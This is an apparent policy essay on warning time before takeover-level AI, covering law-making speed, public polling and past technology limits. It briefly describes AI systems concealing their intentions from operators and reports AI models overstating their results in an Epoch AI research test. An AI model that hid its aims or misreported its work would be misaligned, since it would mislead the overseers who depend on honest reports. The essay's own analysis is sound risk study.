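Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His counterexamples are a baseball bat with its weight moved towards the hitting area, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The bat and the suitcase show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to find these ideas. Nuclear fission is a better comparison. Chemists discovered it unexpectedly in December 1938, but building the first bomb took an immense industrial effort, and it did not explode until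 July 1945. The AI Byrnes describes would need no such effort, so fission is better evidence that a discovery can be sudden than that danger can quickly follow.

The history of the board game Go is a closer comparison to AI. *The Problem* points out that within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But earlier programs had spent years within the range of human skill, so whether Go counts as a sudden jump depends on when an observer would have started to worry.

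Byrnes also drew an analogy to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It had remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, so he supposed that a proof was hard to find. He argued that the proof did not have to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them. The brain's learning method might likewise be hard to discover without being complicated.

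On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

The proof supports Byrnes on one point, that a problem can go unsolved for 167 years and then be solved with little public warning. It gives less support to the hope for a simple answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. But *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that a group at Anthropic working with Claude published a version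 of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. That is more than 200 times shorter after five days, and nobody knows how much shorter the proof will get.

The way Alpöge found the proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's view. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expected language models to remain productivity tools, like a search engine or a code editor. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search but credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result, whereas no such checker exists for theories of the brain. Still, if language models can help find Byrnes's missing method, it may arrive sooner than the 5 to 25 years he guessed. Limits on large language models would then have the second benefit of slowing the search for their successor.

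Byrnes had already softened his view of language models by then. In an interview in about February 2026 with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he withdrew his prediction that they would "plateau", since they keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do. He admitted that they were more powerful than he would have guessed earlier. But he still thought they could not spend months inventing new ideas and building on them, and he still expected a new kind of AI to go from almost unknown to superintelligent in two years or less.

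Byrnes was less sure whether this weakness would prevent language models from taking over. When Liron suggested that a takeover might not require new ideas, Byrnes leaned towards thinking it would, but later said he did not know. If new ideas aren't required, the first takeover-level AI could be a language model built by a famous company in a large data centre, so governments would at least know where to look.

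### The pace of progress in 2026

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same standard conditions and 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

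This is discouraging for warning time. An official who had planned to act once AI could handle unfamiliar problems would have had about eight months between seeing almost no ability and seeing a great deal. The gap between 70.3% and 100% for a single model also shows how much a result can depend on how the test is run, so two regulators could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. But solving puzzles is not dangerous in itself, and a short puzzle doesn't require the months of accumulated thought that Byrnes says language models cannot manage.

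Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) is more reassuring. Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%. This suggests that humans were still supplying some of the essential ideas in AI research, which matters if automating that research is what would make progress explosive.

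But the test also shows how such reassurance can fail. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a regulator who relied on those would have been misled. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are hard to interpret. Testers will need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries to keep measuring this ability. Regulators also can't infer much from the 15% figure about how long the rest will take, given how quickly the puzzle scores rose.

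Many forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November, after METR reported on AI research inside Anthropic. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, will start in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the odds that an AI able to take over AI research will appear in 2027 below 50%. He also points out that many of these forecasters were only catching up with what the companies had been saying for months.

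Opinions on timing still vary widely. Patel (2026) brought together the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. A legislature could do a great deal before 2040 but very little before the end of 2027.

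### How long does a law take?

The EU AI Act is a fair example of ordinary lawmaking on a difficult subject:

| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Negotiators reach a political agreement | December 2023 | 32 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 51 |
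| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |

The original proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them much more urgent. Even counting from that release, enforcement took 44 months to begin. Part of that delay was time the Act deliberately gives companies to prepare, which a frightened legislature could shorten.

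Emergency laws can be far quicker. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. That was 55 days after the World Health Organization gave a clear public warning by declaring an international emergency on 30 January.

That speed depended on earlier work. Officials based much of the Act on a bill they had drafted for an influenza pandemic, and ministers imposed England's lockdown under a public health law from 1984. An emergency AI law would have much less to build on. Legislators could copy parts of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but no government has a register of AI chips or enough trained inspectors.

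The forecasts imply very different results for the two kinds of law:

| Warning time | Whose forecast | A law as slow as the AI Act | An emergency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | Byrnes, at the low end | Too late | Too late |
| 6 to 12 months | Christiano's 2026 scenario | Too late | Possible |
| 2 years | Byrnes, at the high end | Too late | Possible, if anyone notices |
| 4 years | Christiano's 2018 slow takeoff | In force, but its duties for powerful models have not begun | Possible |
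| About 13 years | Erdil's median for full automation | Possible | Possible |

The 6 to 12 months in the table is the period in which Christiano sees a meaningful risk of takeover, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The four-year figure is also a high estimate, because takeover-level AI could appear during the boom instead of after it.

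A law that legislators could pass in two months may still have no effect by then. The draft treaty would give owners 120 days to move their chips to declared sites, so an emergency law modeled on it would take about six months from the first alarm to get the chips moved. An executive order can only use existing powers, but it is faster. For example, Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving a government directive.

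### The deadline comes before the takeover

Legislators' deadline for preventing an AI takeover falls before the takeover itself. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before the takeover.

Kokotajlo gives three examples in which no AI yet controls anything important. In the first, a company has safely contained a dangerous AI, but competitors are about to build their own and there is no time to dissuade them. In the second, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow them down. In the third, AI-generated persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

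*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that the leading companies protect their models poorly. If a rival country stole a model halfway through an intelligence explosion, the company that built it might discover that the model was dangerous but be unable to stop the danger by halting its own work.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that there is no single point of no return, because it depends on what people can do. A net that can stop only a slow ball has to catch it early in its fall, while a stronger net can wait. Kokotajlo agreed, and the correction makes the idea more useful for policy. Each policy lever has its own deadline:

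latest useful warning = date the lever stops working − time needed to put it in place.

Suppose that by the end of 2028 too many AI chips will be scattered around the world for inspectors to control. Work on a chip law that took 63 months, like the AI Act, would have had to begin in September 2023. Work on an emergency law, followed by 120 days of moving chips, could begin as late as July 2028. For the AI that Byrnes fears, which would need little computing power, the deadline is probably the day somebody publishes the method, and people might not recognise it at the time.

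By the same formula, a government can gain as much time by drafting its law and training its inspectors in advance as by noticing the danger earlier. This preparation does not require predicting when the danger will appear.

### Do people get used to each advance?

A long warning helps only if people treat it as one. Byrnes asked Barten to imagine someone predicting in 2003 that governments would surely be considering drastic new policies by the time AI could pass for a human in conversation, excel in PhD-level exams in every field, persuade people better than any human and find unknown software flaws. Byrnes thinks everyone in a 2003 audience would have agreed. He says AI can now do all these things, and people get used to each new achievement within days.

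If he is right, gradual development can make people less alarmed. They compare a new model with last month's model, not with what they thought possible in 2003, and no single step seems large enough to justify a drastic response. People can abandon safety assumptions in the same way. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes recalled that people used to say nobody would give a powerful AI access to the internet. Companies then did so, and people stopped making the argument.

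A thought experiment can't establish how a real audience in 2003 would have reacted, and its prediction has not entirely failed. Several governments have passed AI laws, and proposals to halt AI development now receive consideration they would not have received in 2003. Byrnes also thinks people are right, if only by coincidence, to treat language models as a normal technology. People's calm about fairly safe systems doesn't prove they would stay calm about dangerous ones.

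The opposing argument is that people get used to AI's abilities but not to harm. A warning shot is an AI incident alarming enough to make governments act and small enough to survive. Unlike a rising test score, it has a date, victims and somebody to blame. It can make voters accept sacrifices they would have refused a week earlier, and it gives politicians a reason to put aside other business. Gradual development makes warning shots more likely, because less capable systems would try dangerous things before more capable ones did. AI systems caused several alarming incidents in 2026 alone.

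Yudkowsky's point about concealment is a serious problem for this hope. An AI that partly understands its situation may avoid whatever its operators would punish, and he expects them to mistake this for good behaviour. Visible incidents would then come mostly from systems too weak to hide their intentions. As AI improved, incidents might become rarer while the danger grew, and the public could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem was being solved.

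People also have to draw the right lesson from an incident. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, a government may order better security for hospitals, which would do nothing to prevent takeover-level AI. If many small incidents occur and each is followed by a repair, people could get as used to accidents as they are to new AI abilities.

Waiting for a clearer warning is also risky. Patel introduced the Kokotajlo–Erdil debate with a line from it: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Commercial pressure might end a pause that few people understand. But waiting for people to understand leaves less time to write the law, and an incident that convinced everyone might come after the point of no return.

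## Is the public becoming more aware of existential risk from AI?

People could learn to fear an AI takeover from campaigners, scientists and the news, even if development isn't gradual. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness of existential risk from AI in the United States since December 2022. It asks roughly 300 adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who mentions AI is counted as aware, including those who write "robots" or "computers" but not those who write only "technology".

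The question doesn't mention AI, so it picks out people who connect AI with extinction without a hint. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), their share has risen almost fivefold:

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
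| Summer 2026 | 34% |

By 19 September 2026, Barten had published another post, headed "55% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk".

### Could the rise be chance?

With 300 respondents, the margin of error on 34% is

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.054,

or about 5 points either way. The rise from 24% has a wider margin, about 7 points, because both figures are uncertain. The true rise was therefore probably between 3 and 17 points. If awareness had not changed at all, two surveys of this size would differ by 10 points less than 1% of the time.

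The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The Existential Risk Observatory also suggests, more speculatively, that awareness is now rising faster. It rose by about 0.45 percentage points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by about 1.25 points a month after that, about as fast as in the months after the release of ChatGPT. But with so few respondents, the change of pace could also be chance.

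The five earlier surveys are better evidence than the 55%, because the heading gives neither its sample nor its question. If the 55% came from another 300 people who answered the same question, a jump of 21 points in a month or two would be far too large to be chance, and the news might explain it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Soon afterwards a senior safety researcher put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organisations around the world reported it, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

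A margin of error accounts only for chance differences between a random sample and the population. The Observatory's sample isn't random, because it recruits respondents through Prolific, a website whose users sign up to answer surveys for money. These users may spend more time online and read more about AI than other Americans. Surveying 30,000 of them would shrink the margin to about half a point, but the estimate for the country could be just as far off.

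The trend is more trustworthy than the level, because a constant bias would affect every survey in the series equally. But the bias may have changed. For instance, if researchers now run more studies about AI on Prolific, AI will come to mind more easily when Prolific users are asked about something else. The Existential Risk Observatory doesn't consider 34% very meaningful by itself, and notes that some participants don't take all the questions seriously.

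### Why do other polls give such different figures?

Commenters on the Existential Risk Observatory's post about the 24% result pointed out that people can know about the danger from AI and still think other dangers are more likely. Two people who put AI among their top three causes of extinction may also disagree greatly about how likely extinction is. Barten doubted that the first point mattered much, because people rarely worry about three other causes of extinction.

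A YouGov poll partly supports him. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Only 16% chose AI. On average people picked about two causes, so many of those who left AI out could have added it.

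That 16% is surprisingly lower than the 24% the Observatory found four months later, since a list reminds people that AI is an option, though it also reminds them of the other options. The samples differ too. YouGov weighted its respondents to match the adult population, although they also came from an opt-in panel. Age alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since only 21% of YouGov's respondents under 30 chose AI.

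The figures are much higher when polls ask about AI alone. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In a September 2026 poll by Politico and the pollster Public First, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the share as about two-thirds. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the highest share, with 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 27% of registered voters in a poll described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

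| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI from a list of extinction causes | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Named AI without a prompt | Existential Risk Observatory, December 2025 | 24% |
| AI is likely to destroy humanity | YouGov, October 2025, reported by SmarterArticles | 53% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Named AI without a prompt | Existential Risk Observatory, summer 2026 | 34% |
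| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico and Public First, September 2026, reported by Common Dreams | 63% |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |

Much of this spread comes from the wording. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but can't call extinction likely. Some people also express concern about almost any danger a pollster mentions. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% said they were concerned.

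Only polls that repeat the same question can measure a trend, so the Observatory's 7% and Quinnipiac's 73% do not show that awareness grew tenfold.

### Do other repeated questions show a rise?

Some surveys show growing concern about extinction from AI, though the increases are much smaller than the Observatory's. In Britain, YouGov has asked people to choose extinction causes from a list since 2016. The share choosing AI was 5% that year and rose by 10 points in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of Australian adults saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years in October 2025, up from 20% two years earlier.

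American concern has also fallen at times. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024, only 36% were, according to MarketingProfs. The Observatory ran no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, so it would have missed a dip between those dates. Pollsters conducted the September 2026 polls within weeks of the researchers' warnings, so respondents may have been reacting to the news, and their concern could fade as it did after 2023.

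General unease about AI has barely changed since August 2023. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Between 2023 and 2026, the Observatory's figure rose from 12% to 34%. Both results could be right, because people who already disliked AI over jobs or misinformation may have added extinction to their reasons, which would raise the Observatory's figure without changing Pew's. Prolific users may also have changed more than other Americans.

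Much of the recent rise in concern has come from liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The shares are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The parties are similarly divided over AI's risks in general. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called these risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

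This makes a treaty harder to ratify and maintain, since it would normally need the votes of two-thirds of US senators and would have to survive changes of government for decades. But the parties are closer on what the government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September using a randomly recruited panel. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, with similar shares in both parties.

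### Do people care enough to press for strong rules?

Large majorities support regulation when pollsters ask about it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% only wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

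A law requiring safety standards could therefore be popular, while a ban like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues starts with much less support. Even the 30% were answering an easy question, because it mentioned neither a treaty nor the downsides of a long halt. Jamie E and Moss (2023) polled Americans on a statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and similarly warned in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that people who agree with the statement may not support any particular policy that follows from it.

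The Existential Risk Observatory is more hopeful about this. In its surveys, people who are aware of the risk, and some who aren't, often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause. But when awareness was 24%, it still thought a majority was unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at extinction. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the work of raising awareness is nearly done if a quarter of the public names AI among its top three extinction risks.

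The poll by Jain is a good test of that view because it also measured how much AI mattered to voters. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to people's political priorities.

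The warnings in September did not make AI a top concern for voters. Shortly before the midterm elections in November, voters were most concerned about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Gallup polling reported in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey that likewise put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. People do seem to feel strongly about AI when it affects them locally. The same article cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

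These rankings matter because politicians have limited time and want to be re-elected. A politician who ignores a danger that 73% of people fear loses few votes if almost none of those people base their vote on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public gives an issue little attention, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. In the United States, that would currently favour the technology industry, which has money, lobbyists and campaign groups working against regulation.

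Studies of how opinions spread have put the tipping point that Barten hopes for at somewhere between 10% and 25% of a group, when that minority is committed and keeps pressing its view until others adopt it. By the Observatory's measure, awareness in the United States passed 25% in 2026. But that measure counts people who write "robots" third on a list, after nuclear war and an asteroid, which doesn't show that kind of commitment. The 6% of voters who rank AI as a top issue are a closer match, though some of them may care about jobs or want AI to develop faster.

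Public fear may also lead to rules that don't prevent an AI takeover. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. A government could respond to the larger fear by keeping criminals away from powerful models, while companies continued to train models that might take over by themselves.

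### Can campaigners create lasting concern?

Campaigners can warn people about extinction or about harms closer to home. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of such messages on 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the weakest theme and jobs and children were the strongest. Other polling also suggests that jobs are a promising subject. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

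The choice seems clear for a campaigner who wants the largest possible movement against AI companies, but it is harder for someone who wants to prevent takeover-level AI. A government can respond to fear for children by setting age limits on chatbots, and to fear for jobs by paying workers who lose them, but neither policy would stop a training run. A campaign about jobs helps prevent a takeover only if its supporters also accept limits on the most powerful systems. They might, since most Americans want the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. One law could attempt both.

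Some people become much more worried when they hear the argument that AI could cause extinction at length. In March 2026, people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* filled in the same survey before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 of them. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who considered the risk a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

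A 20-point increase in one evening is large, but these people had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same talk would affect people with no interest in AI. The survey also had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants. Soares, who ran the survey with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, is a co-author of the book. Most importantly, the survey was taken at the end of the event, so it can't show whether the audience stayed worried.

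Barten's suggested funding scheme has the same weakness. He wants donors to ask each awareness project how many people it reached and what proportion changed their minds, measured through Prolific surveys, and then to fund the most effective projects. He thinks such a fund could easily use millions of dollars. The scheme would be better than choosing projects by instinct, but if researchers surveyed people straight after a video, it would reward videos for shocking people. The researchers would need to ask again several months later, compare the viewers with similar people who had not seen the video, and find out whether any of them had contacted a politician or changed their vote.

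### What do policymakers believe?

Policymakers' beliefs could matter more than the public's, because a few officials can act before most voters notice a danger, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed. Barten's strategy includes awareness among policymakers and researchers as well as the public, and he stresses that all three groups need to understand the right kind of threat.

Yet nobody appears to have surveyed legislators or senior officials as the Observatory has surveyed the public. The evidence is mostly statements by individual politicians, which are hard to interpret. After the September warnings, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing and said, "We need to pump the brakes", as Common Dreams reported. He spoke of preventing "grave harm", which could mean extinction, mass unemployment or cyberattacks. Politicians may also repeat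 a popular worry they don't share, or keep quiet about a real one for fear of sounding foolish.

An anonymous survey of legislators and their staff, using the Observatory's open question, would be cheap and would help distinguish what they privately believe from what they say in public. It would also need to include a question about what they would do about the danger, since an alarmed official might prefer to win the AI race rather than stop it.

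## Has public alarm produced binding limits on other technologies?

Byrnes expects alarm about AI to lead to weak rules because he thinks alarm about pandemics, biological weapons and climate change did. But those three cases differ a good deal in how far alarm led to legally binding limits, and frightened governments did restrict other technologies, in one case within five months.

### Gain-of-function research

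Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Virologists use it to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, and critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start one. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that, as far as he knew, the research had always been legal, even after COVID.

Public alarm about making viruses more dangerous in the lab predates COVID. After two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, an outcry in 2012 led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals one at a time, according to the National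 Institutes of Health's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). *Research Reviews*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four projects up to 2024. Officials approved two with changes and refused to pay for the dangerous parts of the other two.

None of this made the research illegal. Florida is the one clear exception to Byrnes's claim. Florida Statutes' *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023) bans work that is reasonably likely to create such a pathogen, whoever pays for it, but virologists can still do the work in other states, such as Georgia.

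Federal policy has tightened since Byrnes wrote. President Trump promised new restrictions in May 2025, but the deadlines passed without any, as Reason (2025) reported. The restrictions came in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home or abroad. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay paused until the agency has written detailed rules, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

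But laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would take a new statute, according to a footnote in the policy. Senator Rand Paul has introduced oversight bills several times, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

Byrnes is still right about the law in most of the United States, but the government has now settled the funding argument he described as the current battle. That decision came 14 years after the first moratorium, and a pandemic killed millions of people in between. Funding rules also work better on virologists, many of whom depend on public grants, than they would on AI companies that raise billions of dollars themselves.

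The new policy also shows how hard it is to ban a type of research. Scientists first decide themselves whether their work meets the definition, and a review board may audit up to a quarter of those who say it doesn't. Designing a dangerous virus only on a computer is still allowed, unless the work involves a country or institution on a US list of concern. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The AI industry, which is much richer than microbiology, would make the same complaint about a ban on AI research.

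### The Soviet bioweapons programme

A binding ban on biological weapons followed public alarm fairly quickly. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near a US Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the deaths helped turn the public against both chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons the next year. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

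The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

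Byrnes is right about this case, but the treaty is obviously flawed because it provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections and gave up in 2001, after the United States rejected their draft. The example is therefore better evidence about unverified treaties than about treaties in general. It is still a bad sign for the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because that draft would also let a suspected country veto an inspection of itself.

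Most countries seem to have kept their promise, including the United States, which doubted how useful the weapons would be in battle and had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies instead. That is a respectable result for arms control, but a much less encouraging model for preventing an AI takeover, because one large secret programme would be enough to cause one.

### Climate change and carbon taxes

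Byrnes wrote that climate change is widely regarded in the United States as an existential danger or nearly so, but that carbon taxes are still deeply unpopular. As evidence of the alarm, he cited 56% agreeing that "humanity is doomed" and 55% agreeing that the things they most value will be destroyed.

Both figures match a survey by Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government*, which covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, with 1,000 in each, rather than Americans in general. The results for all ten countries together were 55.7% and 54.8%. Among the young Americans, they were 46% and 42%.

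The question was also easy to agree with. Respondents read a list of gloomy thoughts and said whether climate change made them think each one. Ritchie points out in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* that people may mean different things by "doomed" and may answer without much reflection, though she believes many of them do mean it.

*Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (2024) later surveyed 15,793 Americans in the same age group and found more alarm. Climate change made 63% think, at least "moderately", that humanity is doomed, and 58% that what they most value will be destroyed. Byrnes's numbers are therefore about right for young Americans. Neither survey included anyone over 25, and older people cast most of the votes.

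His point about taxes holds up better. The United States has never had a federal carbon tax. Voters in Washington State, who tend to support environmental policies, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. France dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, and Canada abolished its carbon charge on consumers in 2025.

But a carbon tax is only one kind of limit. Caps on emissions also raise prices, though less visibly. Since 2005 the European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and those emissions have roughly halved. Washington State's legislature passed a cap in 2021. When opponents tried to repeal it in 2024, voters kept it by a wide margin, though they had twice rejected a carbon tax.

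Worldwide limits on greenhouse gas emissions have been weak. The climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to the US Senate put global warming on front pages in 1988, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target, and global emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025.

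Climate policy raises the cost of heating and travel for almost everybody. A halt to training more powerful AI would burden ordinary people much less, at least at first. Under the draft treaty, they could keep using their current AI models but would forgo the benefits of more powerful ones. The losses would fall first on AI companies and their investors, who are few but well organised.

### The ozone layer

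The standard example of success is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty in 1987, 13 years after the original warning.

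The first version of the Montreal Protocol was far too weak, requiring rich countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end production altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and use of the worst chemicals has fallen by about 99%. This is good evidence for passing a modest AI law now in the hope of a stronger one later. The protocol worked because scientists kept measuring the damage and the rules became cheaper to obey.

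Limits on CFCs became cheaper because companies developed substitutes. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. It fought regulation for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Some substitutes weren't ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish them.

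The main violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating without inspecting factories because the gas drifts to measuring stations in other countries, but it still went on for about six years.

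### Nuclear weapons

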